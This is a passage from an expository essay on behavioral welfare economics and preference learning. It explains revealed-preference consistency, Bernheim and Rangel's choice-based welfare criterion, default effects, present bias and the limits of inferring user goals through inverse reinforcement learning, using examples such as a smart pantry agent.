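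Now multiply both budgets by a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count a basket as one she rejected only if she could have afforded it with the smaller budget. The first week's choice counts against the fruit basket only while

*18e ≥ 16*, or *e ≥ 0.89*

and the second week's choice counts against the chips basket only while

*14e ≥ 12*, or *e ≥ 0.86*

The contradiction requires both, so it disappears once *e* falls below 0.89, which is her score on Afriat's index. A fully consistent record scores 1. Her purchases fit those of a shopper with one ranking who is willing to waste about 11% of her budget.

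The score doesn't explain the inconsistency. Perhaps the shop put fruit at the top of the page in the second week, or she had guests.

A high score doesn't show that her choices are good for her, either. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone whose behavior consistently minimizes his happiness, through a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. His choices fit a ranking perfectly, but the ranking is the reverse of what he wants. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, give a less extreme example. A man gets 1 unit of enjoyment from drinking and loses 2 from being drunk, so he would be better off sober. But whenever he decides, he treats his state of mind as something the drink won't change. Drinking then always looks better by 1 unit, so he makes the same choice every time, which is entirely consistent but leaves him at −1.

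Some records score 1 because they leave almost no room for inconsistency. Forty reorders of the same pack of coffee can't contradict one another, and neither can the choices of an employee who never changes her default contribution.

### What an agent needs to log

Rubinstein and Salant argue that a theory of choice should use any information an observer has beyond the options and the choice. An agent often has this information, especially when it lists the options itself. A good entry for the coffee might record that on Sunday at 8:40 p.m. the agent proposed A, B and C, in that order, with A preselected, and that the user chose A.

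An agent can't apply the weak axiom of revealed preference unless it knows which options a user was shown. It should separate the products she looked at from those further down a page she never scrolled.

Order matters because many people stop at the first acceptable option. A user who does this and takes the third result has found the first two unacceptable, but her choice is no evidence about the fourth. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a person who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the one on top. An observer who didn't know how he chose would think he preferred candidate A to candidate B.

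The retirement plans show why the log should record the default. It should also record the time of each choice, so the agent can tell whether a user's taste has changed or she goes back and forth, and can spot patterns such as different orders late at night. How long she had to decide also matters, since someone in a hurry may pick the best of the few options she had time to consider.

Finally, the agent should record who proposed the options and who set the default. A user may accept a suggestion because she trusts its source, which will often be the agent, just as some employees seem to have trusted their company.

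These details are useful only if they vary. If the agent ticks brand A every week, even a perfect log can't show whether the user loves A or would accept whatever the agent ticked.

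## Counting only unambiguous choices

Suppose the agent varies which coffee it ticks and finds that the shopper's orders follow the tick. The log may still show that she has never bought instant coffee when either brand was on the screen, whichever item was ticked. The agent can act on that without knowing which of the two brands she prefers.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) builds a criterion of welfare from this idea. The criterion defers to a person's choices where they agree and leaves the options unranked where they conflict, without trying to work out what she really wants. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) offers several reasons for tying welfare to choice so directly. People's choices may be a good guide to how well their lives go, a general policy of deferring to choices may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect for its own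 sake.

### Which features belong to the frame

In this approach a choice situation has two parts, a set of options and an "ancillary condition", which is another name for a frame.

Bernheim and Rangel decide what belongs to the frame by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. If a planner has to give a person either a red car or a green one, the color means the same thing whoever chooses. The color is therefore part of the option, and the planner can learn from which car the person would have picked. The hour at which the person chooses belongs to the frame, because it describes her act of choosing, which no longer takes place when the planner chooses for her. The test suits agents well, since an agent takes over choices that its user used to make.

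If an analyst removed conflicts by treating "a large bag chosen at noon" and "a large bag chosen at night" as different options, a large bag chosen by the pantry would be a third option, and the owner's record would contain no evidence about it.

How hungry a person is when they eat a snack is part of the option, because it affects how much they get out of the snack no matter who picked it. A fair comparison between a choice made at noon and one made at night therefore has to be about the same snack, eaten at the same hour and with the same appetite.

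The test works only if the person doesn't mind who chooses. Bernheim describes someone who splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. That person might be happier if someone else imposed a split that gave him everything, but none of his own choices could reveal that. A user who picks her sister's birthday present may likewise care about choosing it herself. If so, having an agent buy the same present would not be equivalent for her.

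The last ingredient is the set of welfare-relevant choices, which the analyst counts as evidence about welfare. Every choice starts in this set, and the analyst needs a reason to remove one.

### The relation P*

The criterion itself is one line. For two options *x* and *y*,

*x P\* y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available,

counting only welfare-relevant choices. She then unambiguously chooses *x* over *y*. She doesn't have to choose *x* every time, since she may prefer some third option. If all her choices fit a single ranking, P\* is that ranking, and the criterion gives the same answers as ordinary welfare economics.

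P\* can't be circular. Suppose it were, with *x P\* y*, *y P\* z* and *z P\* x*, and offer her all three. She can't choose *y* because *x* is available, *z* because *y* is, or *x* because *z* is. But she has to choose one of them, even if one of the options is to take nothing, so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for a circle of any length. This matters because an agent following a circular ranking could keep swapping one thing for another forever, recording each swap as an improvement.

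The proof relies on knowing what the person would choose from the full set. If the record contains only the three evenings when the diner took pie over brownies, brownies over crème caramel, and crème caramel over pie, P\* forms a circle. If a waiter then offers him all three desserts and he takes the pie, pie still ranks above brownies, and brownies above crème caramel. But he has now chosen pie when crème caramel was available as well as the reverse, so those two are unranked and the circle is broken. The ranking is incomplete, since pie beats brownies and brownies beat crème caramel without pie beating crème caramel, but it still shows that brownies and crème caramel would each be a poor choice from the full menu.

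The criterion also never ranks an available option above the one she chose, as long as that choice counts. If she picks *y* from a set that includes *x*, then *x P\* y* is false by definition. Bernheim proves that P\* is the only relation that has this property, contains no cycles and respects every unambiguous choice. Any relation that respects unambiguous choices must include every ranking in P\*. If P\* does not rank *x* over *y*, she sometimes chose *y* when *x* was available, so adding that ranking would mean treating her choice as an error. If it was an error, the analyst should have removed it from the welfare-relevant choices at the start.

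### Small bags and large bags

Suppose the pantry's owner can have a small bag of chips this evening, a large bag, or none. When she plans her day at noon, she prefers the small bag to the large one. At nine in the evening, she prefers the large bag to the small one. She ranks having none last both times. She is choosing among the same options for the same hour, and only the time of choosing differs.

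| Choices that count | What P\* gives |
|---|---|
| Noon and evening | Small over none, large over none; small and large unranked |
| Noon only | Small over large over none |
| Evening only | Large over small over none |

If all her choices are counted, either bag is better than none, so a pantry programmed to keep chips out of the house would make her worse off by that standard. Neither size ranks above the other, because she takes the small bag at noon when the large one is also on offer, and does the opposite in the evening.

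So the pantry in the story had no grounds for treating the switch to large bags as either an improvement or a harm. The second conclusion is harder to accept, since she ended up unwilling to pay anything for the appliance.

Bernheim and Rangel reject settling the matter by counting choices, partly because there are many ways to count. She plans her snacks perhaps once a week and eats them most evenings, so a tally of her choices would favor the large bag. But an analyst could count evenings, kinds of situation, or the moments during the day at which she would give each answer, and the result might change. Also, the rare situation may be the one in which she decides best.

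The pantry also can't settle the matter by asking her which of the two choices to follow. If it asks at noon, her answer is another choice made away from the chips, and the dispute was about whether such choices deserve more weight than those made with the bag in front of her. The pantry would need a reason from outside her choices to let that answer cancel the evening ones.

### When to discard a choice

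Bernheim accepts one general reason for discarding a choice, which is that it was a mistake. By his test, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options or what they would lead to, given the information she had, and would have chosen another available option over it in a setting where she understood.

In his example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside earlier but misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, and picks it. That meets the first part of the test. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she would do after looking again. If she prefers pears to apples, she would still pick the yellow box, so her choice wasn't a mistake even though she based it on a false belief.

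The test's main attraction is that it doesn't refer to her true preferences. Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes. Bernheim's test depends instead on what she understood, which an analyst can investigate separately.

A conflict between two choices isn't enough reason to discard either one. Suppose a man would pay one price for an investment of $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and a different price for a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two offers are worth the same to within a few cents. One of the descriptions may have confused him, but the two may also have drawn his attention to different things he cares about. If he then fails a quiz on compound interest, there is a case for discarding his answer about the first offer and keeping his answer about the second.

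Regret isn't enough to show a misunderstanding either. If the woman opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may just have changed her mind. It would be clear that she had misunderstood if she said she forgot that there were pears in it.

The pantry's owner knows what chips are and what is in a large bag. In Kleinberg and colleagues' story, she also knows that she eats chips whenever they are in front of her. She isn't confused about anything, so on these facts temptation doesn't exclude her evening choices, and the two bags stay unranked.

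The answer could change if she expects each evening to eat a handful and put the bag away, but finishes it every time. The pantry could ask her beforehand how much she expects to eat and compare her answer with how much she eats. If she is wrong night after night, she meets the first part of the test. The pantry could then show her the figures with both bags on the counter. If she now takes the small one, she also meets the second part, and there are good grounds for disregarding what she did on earlier evenings. There are no such grounds if she still takes the large one.

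The case for excluding choices is stronger with addiction. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that the brain has a system for learning which cues predict rewards, and that addictive drugs make it malfunction when a person encounters cues she associates with the drug. Her choices around those cues then rest on a faulty prediction, so they would judge her welfare by choices she makes away from them, such as a commitment made in advance. Bernheim insists that this argument is narrow because it depends on findings about drugs, and that it doesn't apply to everyone who plans one thing and does another.

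Many economists generally side with the planner. Bernheim replies that one could equally say that people find happiness by living in the moment and tend to overthink decisions about the future. He wonders whether economists who favor the planner are just hard workers who have done well and want other people to live the way they do. That is a fair warning to anyone designing an agent that would reorganize a user's evenings around her resolutions. But it leaves the pantry's owner without the verdict that most readers of the story would want. If she has a complaint that doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, it may be that the pantry undid her arrangement without permission, which P\* doesn't address.

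### Defaults and the people who ignore them

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion assumes that the analyst knows what a person would choose in every relevant frame. Most data sets record each person's choice in only one frame. For example, an employee joins a company either when its pension plan enrolls people automatically or when it doesn't, and nobody sees what she would have done under the other rule.

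Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to infer some people's preferences from such data. Suppose 90% of employees enroll when enrollment is the default and 50% enroll when it isn't. The informative choices are those that went against the default. The 50% who signed up on their own would presumably also have stayed in if enrolled by default, and the 10% who opted out would presumably not have signed up. Together they make up the 60% who choose the same thing either way, and five-sixths of them want to be in the plan.

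With *E₁* for the share who enroll when enrollment is the default and *E₀* for the share who enroll when it isn't, the proportion of consistent choosers who prefer enrollment is

*E₀ / (E₀ + 1 − E₁) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6*

The other 40% do whatever the default is, so we can't tell from their choices which option they prefer. The share of all employees who prefer enrollment could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

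The calculation requires four assumptions. The first is that the default doesn't change which option a person prefers. This assumption would fail if employees took the default as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that they did, because longer-serving employees, to whom the default didn't apply, didn't move toward the new contribution rate. But Madrian and Shea found that longer-serving employees who joined the plan after the change did favor the default fund.

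The second assumption is that the people who faced one default were similar to those who faced the other, as they would be if the company had assigned the defaults at random. The third is that anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults really prefers it. This assumption is the most likely to cause errors, because the method would not detect a bias that operates under both defaults. Someone who never enrolls because retirement feels unreal to her would count as preferring not to save.

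The fourth assumption is that a default never drives anyone to choose the other option. This rules out an employee who would enroll if the company left it up to her but opt out if it enrolled her automatically. If such employees exist, the method mistakes them for consistent choosers, and most employees could even prefer one option while most choose the other under both defaults.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company that Madrian and Shea studied. There, 85.9% of employees enrolled under the automatic policy and 49.1% under the old one, so 63.2% would have made the same choice under either policy, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll. Goldin and Reck needed further assumptions to estimate what the remaining employees wanted. If those employees had the same preferences as consistent colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay, 70.9% of them preferred to enroll. If they followed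 the default because they had little at stake, the figure was 56.1%. It isn't possible to tell from the data which estimate is closer to the truth.

These facts describe a workforce, and they are less useful to an agent handling one employee's account. In the 90% and 50% example, an employee who opted out has shown what she wants. An employee the company enrolled automatically may be one of the 50 in every 90 who would have signed up anyway, or one of the 40 who would have gone along with either rule.

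### One user, many occasions

Unlike Goldin and Reck, an agent can see the same person choose under both frames. It can observe whether her choice changes, so it doesn't need their assumption that everyone responds to the frame in the same direction.

The shopper bought brand A all 20 times the app ticked it, and 4 of the 20 times it ticked B. P\* leaves the brands unranked because she has bought each with the other available, even though she only went against the tick to buy A. If we apply the formula to occasions instead of people, then on 20% of occasions she would have bought A whichever brand the app ticked, on 0% she would have bought B whichever it ticked, and on the other 80% she went along with the tick.

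The agent may be right to treat that as a reason to buy A. But Goldin and Reck discuss how employees who resist a default may want different things from those who don't, and one person's wants may also differ between the occasions when she resists a default and the occasions when she doesn't. Perhaps the four orders came from weeks when she had guests who liked A, and she was paying attention because of them. On an ordinary Monday she might want B or not care.

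Repeated choices also affect one another. She may order A even though the app has pre-ticked B, because she remembers buying A last week. Goldin and Reck note that even when a data set shows people choosing under several frames, the order of the frames may have changed what they did. An agent can reduce the problem by randomly varying which option is pre-ticked and leaving time between orders, but she may still remember her earlier choices. Her tastes may also change while the agent is collecting evidence.

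The word "never" causes another difficulty. Suppose the shopper has bought A on all 20 occasions when she could have had B. If she would in fact take B one time in ten, the chance of such a record is

*0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%*

so the agent can't be sure that a twenty-first occasion wouldn't break the pattern. In the other direction, one slip of the thumb is enough to destroy a ranking that a hundred orders support. Bernheim's test helps with slips. If she cancels the order a minute later, says she meant to tap A and buys A, she misunderstood what she was ordering and would have chosen otherwise, so the agent can drop that order. It shouldn't drop an order merely because it is unusual.

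### How often there is no ranking

The most common complaint about P\* is that it leaves too much undecided. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) points out that P\* gives no guidance when a person's choices differ between frames, which is when people most want help.

Bernheim replies that the gap reflects a real limit on what anyone knows, and that a partial answer often suffices. Suppose a man has two football tickets, and the lowest price he would accept varies with the frame but always falls between $50 and $60. An agent selling the tickets for him could turn down $45 and accept $65 without knowing where in that range his "real" price lies. It would need to consult him only about offers within the range, such as $55. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their criterion approaches the ordinary one as a person's inconsistencies shrink,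 so small framing effects leave only small gaps.

Even a large framing effect may leave less undecided than one would expect. Employees behave as if opting out of a pension default were extremely burdensome, and economists disagree about whether that burden is real. Bernheim reports that he and two colleagues calculated the best default under each assumption and found that the answer changed surprisingly little, because only employees who opt out bear the burden, and for most of them it is small.

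These replies work for prices and for policies that cover many people. They help less with the pantry, where a decision about what to stock is unavoidable. Leaving the shelf as it is, or empty, is also a choice, and if the options are unranked, doing nothing is no better justified than any other option.

Another objection is that the conclusions depend on which frames the analyst counts. Adding a frame can only remove rankings from P\*, and dropping one can only add them. An analyst who searched long enough could probably find some strange display that would lead the shopper to buy instant coffee, and counting it would remove the one firm conclusion about her. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if the analyst counted every conceivable situation, choice might become almost useless as a guide. They recommend stating which choices are suspect and why, then checking which conclusions hold both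 with and without them. For the pantry, "some chips rather than none" holds in every version in the table, while "small rather than large" holds only when the evening choices are excluded. The check doesn't settle who is right about the evenings, but it shows the designers which conclusion depends on their view.

P\* can also be wrong when it does rank two options. Naik and Reck discuss an objection from Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues about limited attention. Someone may notice only *x* whenever *x* and *y* are both available, and so always choose *x*, even though she would prefer *y* if she noticed it. This could have happened to the earlier shopper who looked at only the first two results on a page. Bernheim and Rangel would discard such choices because the shopper didn't know what her options were, but an agent can do that only if its log shows what she looked at.

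Habit is a similar case. Bernheim imagines an economist who sees that a man never orders salad and proposes that he really prefers it but is a slave to habit. Bernheim sees no reason to believe the economist if the man wouldn't order salad in any setting. That seems right, but testing the economist's claim requires looking at other settings. An agent that had watched the popcorn eaters only at the cinema would have found their choices unambiguous, but people with the same habit behaved differently in a meeting room.

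### Weighing one frame against another

Naik and Reck suggest two ways for a planner to choose for a person whose choices differ between frames. Both assume that her choices in some frame show what she ought to choose, though nobody knows which frame that is. Bernheim doubts that there need be such a frame. The planner can weight each frame by how likely it is to be the right one and pick the option with the highest weighted average. A planner who can't defend any particular weights can instead compare the options by how each does in its worst frame.

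Suppose that at noon the pantry's owner values a small bag at $3 and a large one at $1, and in the evening she values them at $4 and $5. Let *w* be the weight on noon. The small bag is worth $2 more at noon and $1 less in the evening, so it wins on average if

*2w > 1 − w*, or *w > 1/3*

The worst-case rule also favors the small bag, which is worth at least $3 in either frame, while the large one may be worth only $1.

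Both answers assume that a dollar of value at noon is comparable to a dollar in the evening, which her choices don't establish. If an evening dollar stood for ten times as much welfare, she would make the same choices in the evening, but the small bag would win only if noon had a weight above 5/6. The worst-case rule has a related problem. If going without chips leaves her $5 worse off in the evening than at noon, then on a common scale the small bag is worth −$1 in the evening and the large one $0. These are now the bags' worst results, so the rule picks the large bag.

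Naik and Reck set out conditions under which money does provide a common scale. The person must have some starting point at which she is equally well off in both frames, and a given sum of money must improve her life equally in both. More money must also be good for her in every frame, which might not hold for an addict who would spend all of it on the drug. Naik and Reck compare the problem to weighing one person's gains against another's losses, and don't claim to have solved it.

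Some features may not be frames. If the owner gets more out of chips that she picked on impulse, the time of choosing is part of what she enjoys, so her noon and evening choices were between different things and did not conflict. Naik and Reck show how a planner could put a weight on that possibility too. An agent that did all this would reach a definite answer, but the answer would come largely from weights and scales that its designers had chosen.

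### A learner that keeps a partial ranking

A preference learner built on P\* would not use those weights. Most learners give every option a score, which forces any two options into an order. This one would store a list of pairs and record, for each pair, whether the user has chosen the first option when the second was available, whether she has chosen the second when the first was available, and in which frames.

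An agent that counts only unambiguous choices would have to distinguish two kinds of unranked pair. Small and large bags are unranked because the owner's choices conflict, while coffee and tea may be unranked because she has never had the chance to choose between them. Read literally, the definition of P\* would rank coffee above tea and tea above coffee, since she has never chosen either when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by assuming that the analyst knows her choice from every finite set of options. An agent learning from a real log has to require some actual choices between two options before it ranks them, preferably in more than one frame.

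When one option unambiguously beats the others, the learner can recommend it. When the user has never compared the options, it can offer her the choice and learn from what she picks. When her choices conflict, it should not guess. It would tell her that she picks small bags when she plans and large ones in the evening, and leave the decision to her. Until she decides, it might keep buying the small bags because she set up that arrangement herself. The designers would have to defend this as a rule about respecting her arrangements, because P\* doesn't rank the small bags above the large ones.

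The learner would also keep a separate list of the choices it discarded, with the evidence for discarding each one. Most of the difficulty is in getting that evidence. To rank the small bag first, the learner would need evidence that the owner misunderstood something in the evenings, such as how much she was about to eat, but a log of empty packets doesn't record what she expected.

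## Mistakes, and why behavior alone cannot identify them

The third premise lets an agent discard a user's mistaken choices before it infers her preferences from the rest. Bernheim would discard a choice only on evidence that she misunderstood her options. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, ask the looser question of under what conditions people's choices tend to diverge from their interests. One of their examples is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. Her choice may therefore be better evidence of her confusion than of her taste for risk.

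### Five warning signs

Beshears and colleagues' first condition is passive choice. People often keep a default because they put off changing it. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those employees planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none of them did.

Complexity also makes choices less informative, because people delay hard decisions, avoid complicated options and misjudge the ones they pick. Participation in retirement plans is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds they offer.

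The third condition is a lack of experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years, and someone who pays a fee is a third less likely to pay it again the next month. If the convenience of paying late had been worth the fees, experience wouldn't have reduced them so much.

The fourth is marketing by others. Funds that track the S&P 500 hold the same shares, but some charge ten times as much as others, and differences in service don't explain the gap. Beshears and colleagues are less sure that people who prefer Pepsi in a blind tasting but still buy Coke are making a mistake, since these people may enjoy drinking from a Coke bottle.

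Finally, choices are less reliable when the costs and benefits arrive at different times.

An agent that logs what the user saw and bought could check for most of these conditions. They make a mistake more likely, but they don't show that any particular choice was a mistake, or what the user would have chosen otherwise.

Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the choices of experienced people, but this needs care with habits. It makes sense for credit cards, where every late payment produces a bill. The popcorn eaters in the cinema also had plenty of experience, and it seems to have made them less responsive to taste.

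Only the last of the five conditions clearly applies to the pantry's owner, because she gets the pleasure in the evening and the bad effects later.

### Present bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to what happens now relative to everything later. In the usual model, a person counts today's good and bad outcomes in full and multiplies the value of all later ones by *β*, a number below 1. A second factor can shrink that value further with each period of delay, but it isn't needed here.

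In Beshears and colleagues' example, *β* is ½, and an effort that costs 4 units of well-being brings a benefit of 6 one period later. When the person plans ahead, both the cost and the benefit are in the future:

*½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1*

She plans to make the effort. When the time comes, the cost is immediate and only the benefit is discounted:

*½ × 6 − 4 = −1*

So she doesn't make it, and she can go on planning to do it tomorrow indefinitely.

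With chips, the pleasure comes before the harm. Suppose a large bag gives the owner 4 more units of pleasure this evening than a small one, but does 6 more units of harm tomorrow. At noon, the large bag looks worse by 1, since ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1. At nine in the evening, it looks better by 1, since 4 − ½ × 6 = 1.

A second person might have no present bias and suffer only 3 units of harm. In the evening the large bag is better for her by 4 − 3 = 1, the same margin as it seemed to have for the first person. An agent that saw only evenings couldn't tell the two apart, because the evening choice depends on the bias and the harm *h* only through their product, *β × h*. A strong bias with a large harm therefore looks the same as no bias with a small harm.

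The two people differ at noon, when only the second would still plan on the large bag. To tell them apart, the agent needs to see a choice made in advance, such as buying small bags. Even then, Beshears and colleagues say, the agent can't decide which of her choices should count without a further assumption about what is good for her.

### Limits people set on themselves

Phone users make advance choices of this kind when they limit their own screen time. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment that began in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly selected group could also use it to set a daily limit for each app on their phone. A new limit took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override it on the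 spot.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than the others did, a 16% reduction. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits available for three weeks. Someone content with her scrolling would have had little reason to pay for a tool that interrupts it.

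The researchers also offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The lasting effect suggests that using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow.

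Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is higher than the 22 minutes saved by the limits because scrolling less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further. It relies on assumptions about how the habit fades and how people respond to prices. Participants volunteered through social media advertisements, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their own ideal. The researchers expect that a limit feature would have had a smaller effect without this help.

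Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to screen time for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An agent that cut every participant's screen time by 31% would be wrong about most of them. The paper also notes that people can use something more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it.

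People in the control group underestimated their future phone use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. So most of the overuse doesn't seem to come from a false belief about how long they would spend, and Bernheim's test would give little reason to exclude it. An analyst who takes people's advance plans as the standard would count much more of it as a mistake.

### Predicting behavior and inferring a mental state

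Software could have forecast these people's screen time quite accurately from their past use without detecting any of this. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues compare the difficulty to reading sonar. A submarine commander can turn an echo's return time into a distance only because physicists know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. A computer trained on millions of echoes might predict the next echo well, but without the physics it couldn't calculate how far away another submarine was. Clicks and purchases are like the echoes, and the theory needed to interpret them has to come from psychology.

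Medical software has the same problem. Developers often train programs to read X-rays using radiologists' past diagnoses, so the programs learn to predict what a radiologist will say. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicted their diagnoses perfectly would reproduce those errors, even though the hospital wants their best judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such program that corrects for fatigue, and the data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working.

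Engineers usually check this kind of software by holding back part of the data and measuring how well the program predicts it, but this test doesn't catch the problem. The smart pantry would pass because its owner did eat the chips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wants to quit. A program could correctly predict that she will smoke and still be wrong about what she values.

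### A model of browsing past the point of enjoyment

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a simple model of this problem, in which a user looks through posts or videos one at a time. With probability *p*, an item hooks her and she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, she decides deliberately whether to continue. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.

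Each item she wants is worth *v*, and every item costs her *W* in time. On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items, and then views another *p*/(1 − *p*) before she manages to leave. This gives

*average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

Suppose that *q* is 0.9, so that she wants 10 items on average, and that each is worth 1.5 and costs 1 in time.

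| Chance *p* of continuing automatically | Average items viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

A company that judged its service by session length would think the service improved with every increase in *p*, until the user suddenly quit. She quits because, in the model, she can foresee that a visit would leave her worse off once *p* exceeds 5/6. Someone who underestimated how long she would stay might keep coming back even though the visits left her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero net benefit.

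Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If *p* stays at 0 and better videos raise *q* to 13/14, the user again views 14 items on average, but her net benefit is 7 instead of 1.

In that comparison, a company could find a clue in how much session lengths vary, but sometimes even that clue is missing. Suppose each wanted item is worth 3. On a feed where *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.8, the user wants 10 items and views 4 more, for a net benefit of 16 per visit. On a feed where *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.9, she wants 5 and views 9 more, for a net benefit of 1. Swapping *q* and *p* doesn't change the probability of any session length, so the company couldn't distinguish the two feeds by their session lengths, however long it watched.

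A platform could tell these feeds apart with a few survey answers. Kleinberg and colleagues show that users' satisfaction rises with session length on the first feed, but falls on the second once sessions pass a certain length.

Under this model, companies and agents can still use behavior as a guide in some cases. If no item makes it very hard to stop and all items are worth about the same, the choices that produce the longest sessions are also close to the best for users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party host who can safely refill the salad bowl whenever it is empty, but should be more careful about refilling the chips. Similarly, an agent could reorder milk whenever it runs out.

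The model does assume that the user's deliberate wishes are her real ones, which is how it can call the extra items unwanted.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers who train a system by reinforcement learning usually give it a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from someone's behavior to the reward function she seems to be pursuing.

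Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently developed very similar methods for estimating preferences from a series of choices. They say the largest published application is to Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Travelers usually want to get somewhere and are fairly good at it, so their routes are reasonable evidence of their goals.

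Any such method needs a model of how goals lead to behavior. A common one, called Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often but make random errors:

*probability of choosing a is proportional to e^(α × value of a)*

When *α* is 0 the person chooses at random, and as it grows she chooses the best option more reliably. Suppose the pantry's owner takes the large bag on 80% of the evenings when she could have either. The odds are 4 to 1, so with *α* set to 1, the learner infers that the large bag is worth *ln 4*, or about 1.4 units, more to her than the small one. It treats the other 20% of evenings as slips. It can't infer that she prefers the small bag, because in this model random errors don't make the worse option more popular.

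A learner that allows for other kinds of error has a different problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two things. One is her reward function *R*. The other is her planner *p*, which covers how she turns goals into actions, including all her biases. Together they produce her policy *π*, which is what she would do in every situation:

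*p(R) = π*

They then suppose that an observer already knows her whole policy, *π*, and so can predict everything she will ever do. Even this observer can't rule out any reward function. For any reward function *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and outputs *π*, so she could want anything and still behave as she does.

Most ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Some are harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for example, doesn't change what is best for the person. Others disappear if the observer can watch a rational person in enough different settings. But if the person may be irrational, watching more doesn't necessarily help, because the observer can always explain new behavior by changing the planner it assumes.

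### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do, does not rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the owner wants nothing and just does what she does, even though a planner that ignores goals sounds contrived. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does and succeeds perfectly.

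They also show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation of the owner's behavior from its opposite. We can take any account of her goals and biases, reverse the goals, and add a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the new account predicts exactly the same behavior, and its program is barely longer. In this account, she hates everything she seems to like and reliably acts against her own goals.

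Two parts of the argument are less certain. The proofs require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the useless ones, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for instance, thinking of an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

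### One pantry record, two readings

The same problem arises with plausible explanations, not just with the absurd theory that a user hates everything she buys. Suppose that before the smart pantry arrived, its owner bought two small bags of chips every Saturday and finished them by Sunday night. Once, a guest left a large bag, and she finished it in an evening.

| | First reading | Second reading |
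|---|---|---|
| What she wants | Plenty of chips | A few chips |
| Where she goes wrong | In the shop, she underestimates how many she will want | On the sofa, she eats whatever is within reach |
| What she does on Saturday | Buys two small bags | Buys two small bags |
| What she does in the evening | Finishes whatever is there | Finishes whatever is there |
| What the pantry should buy | Large bags | Small bags |

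Both readings fit every entry in the log, and another year of the same entries wouldn't favor either. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that the agent can recover what she wants from the record.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what goals people are likely to have and what counts as behaving sensibly. The observer can't learn these from behavior alone. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge a friend unreasonable, and they often agree with one another. Economists who model biases need something similar. According to Beshears and colleagues, such a model combines an explanation of behavior with a separate set of axioms that determine which estimated preferences count toward welfare.

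### Supplying the missing assumptions

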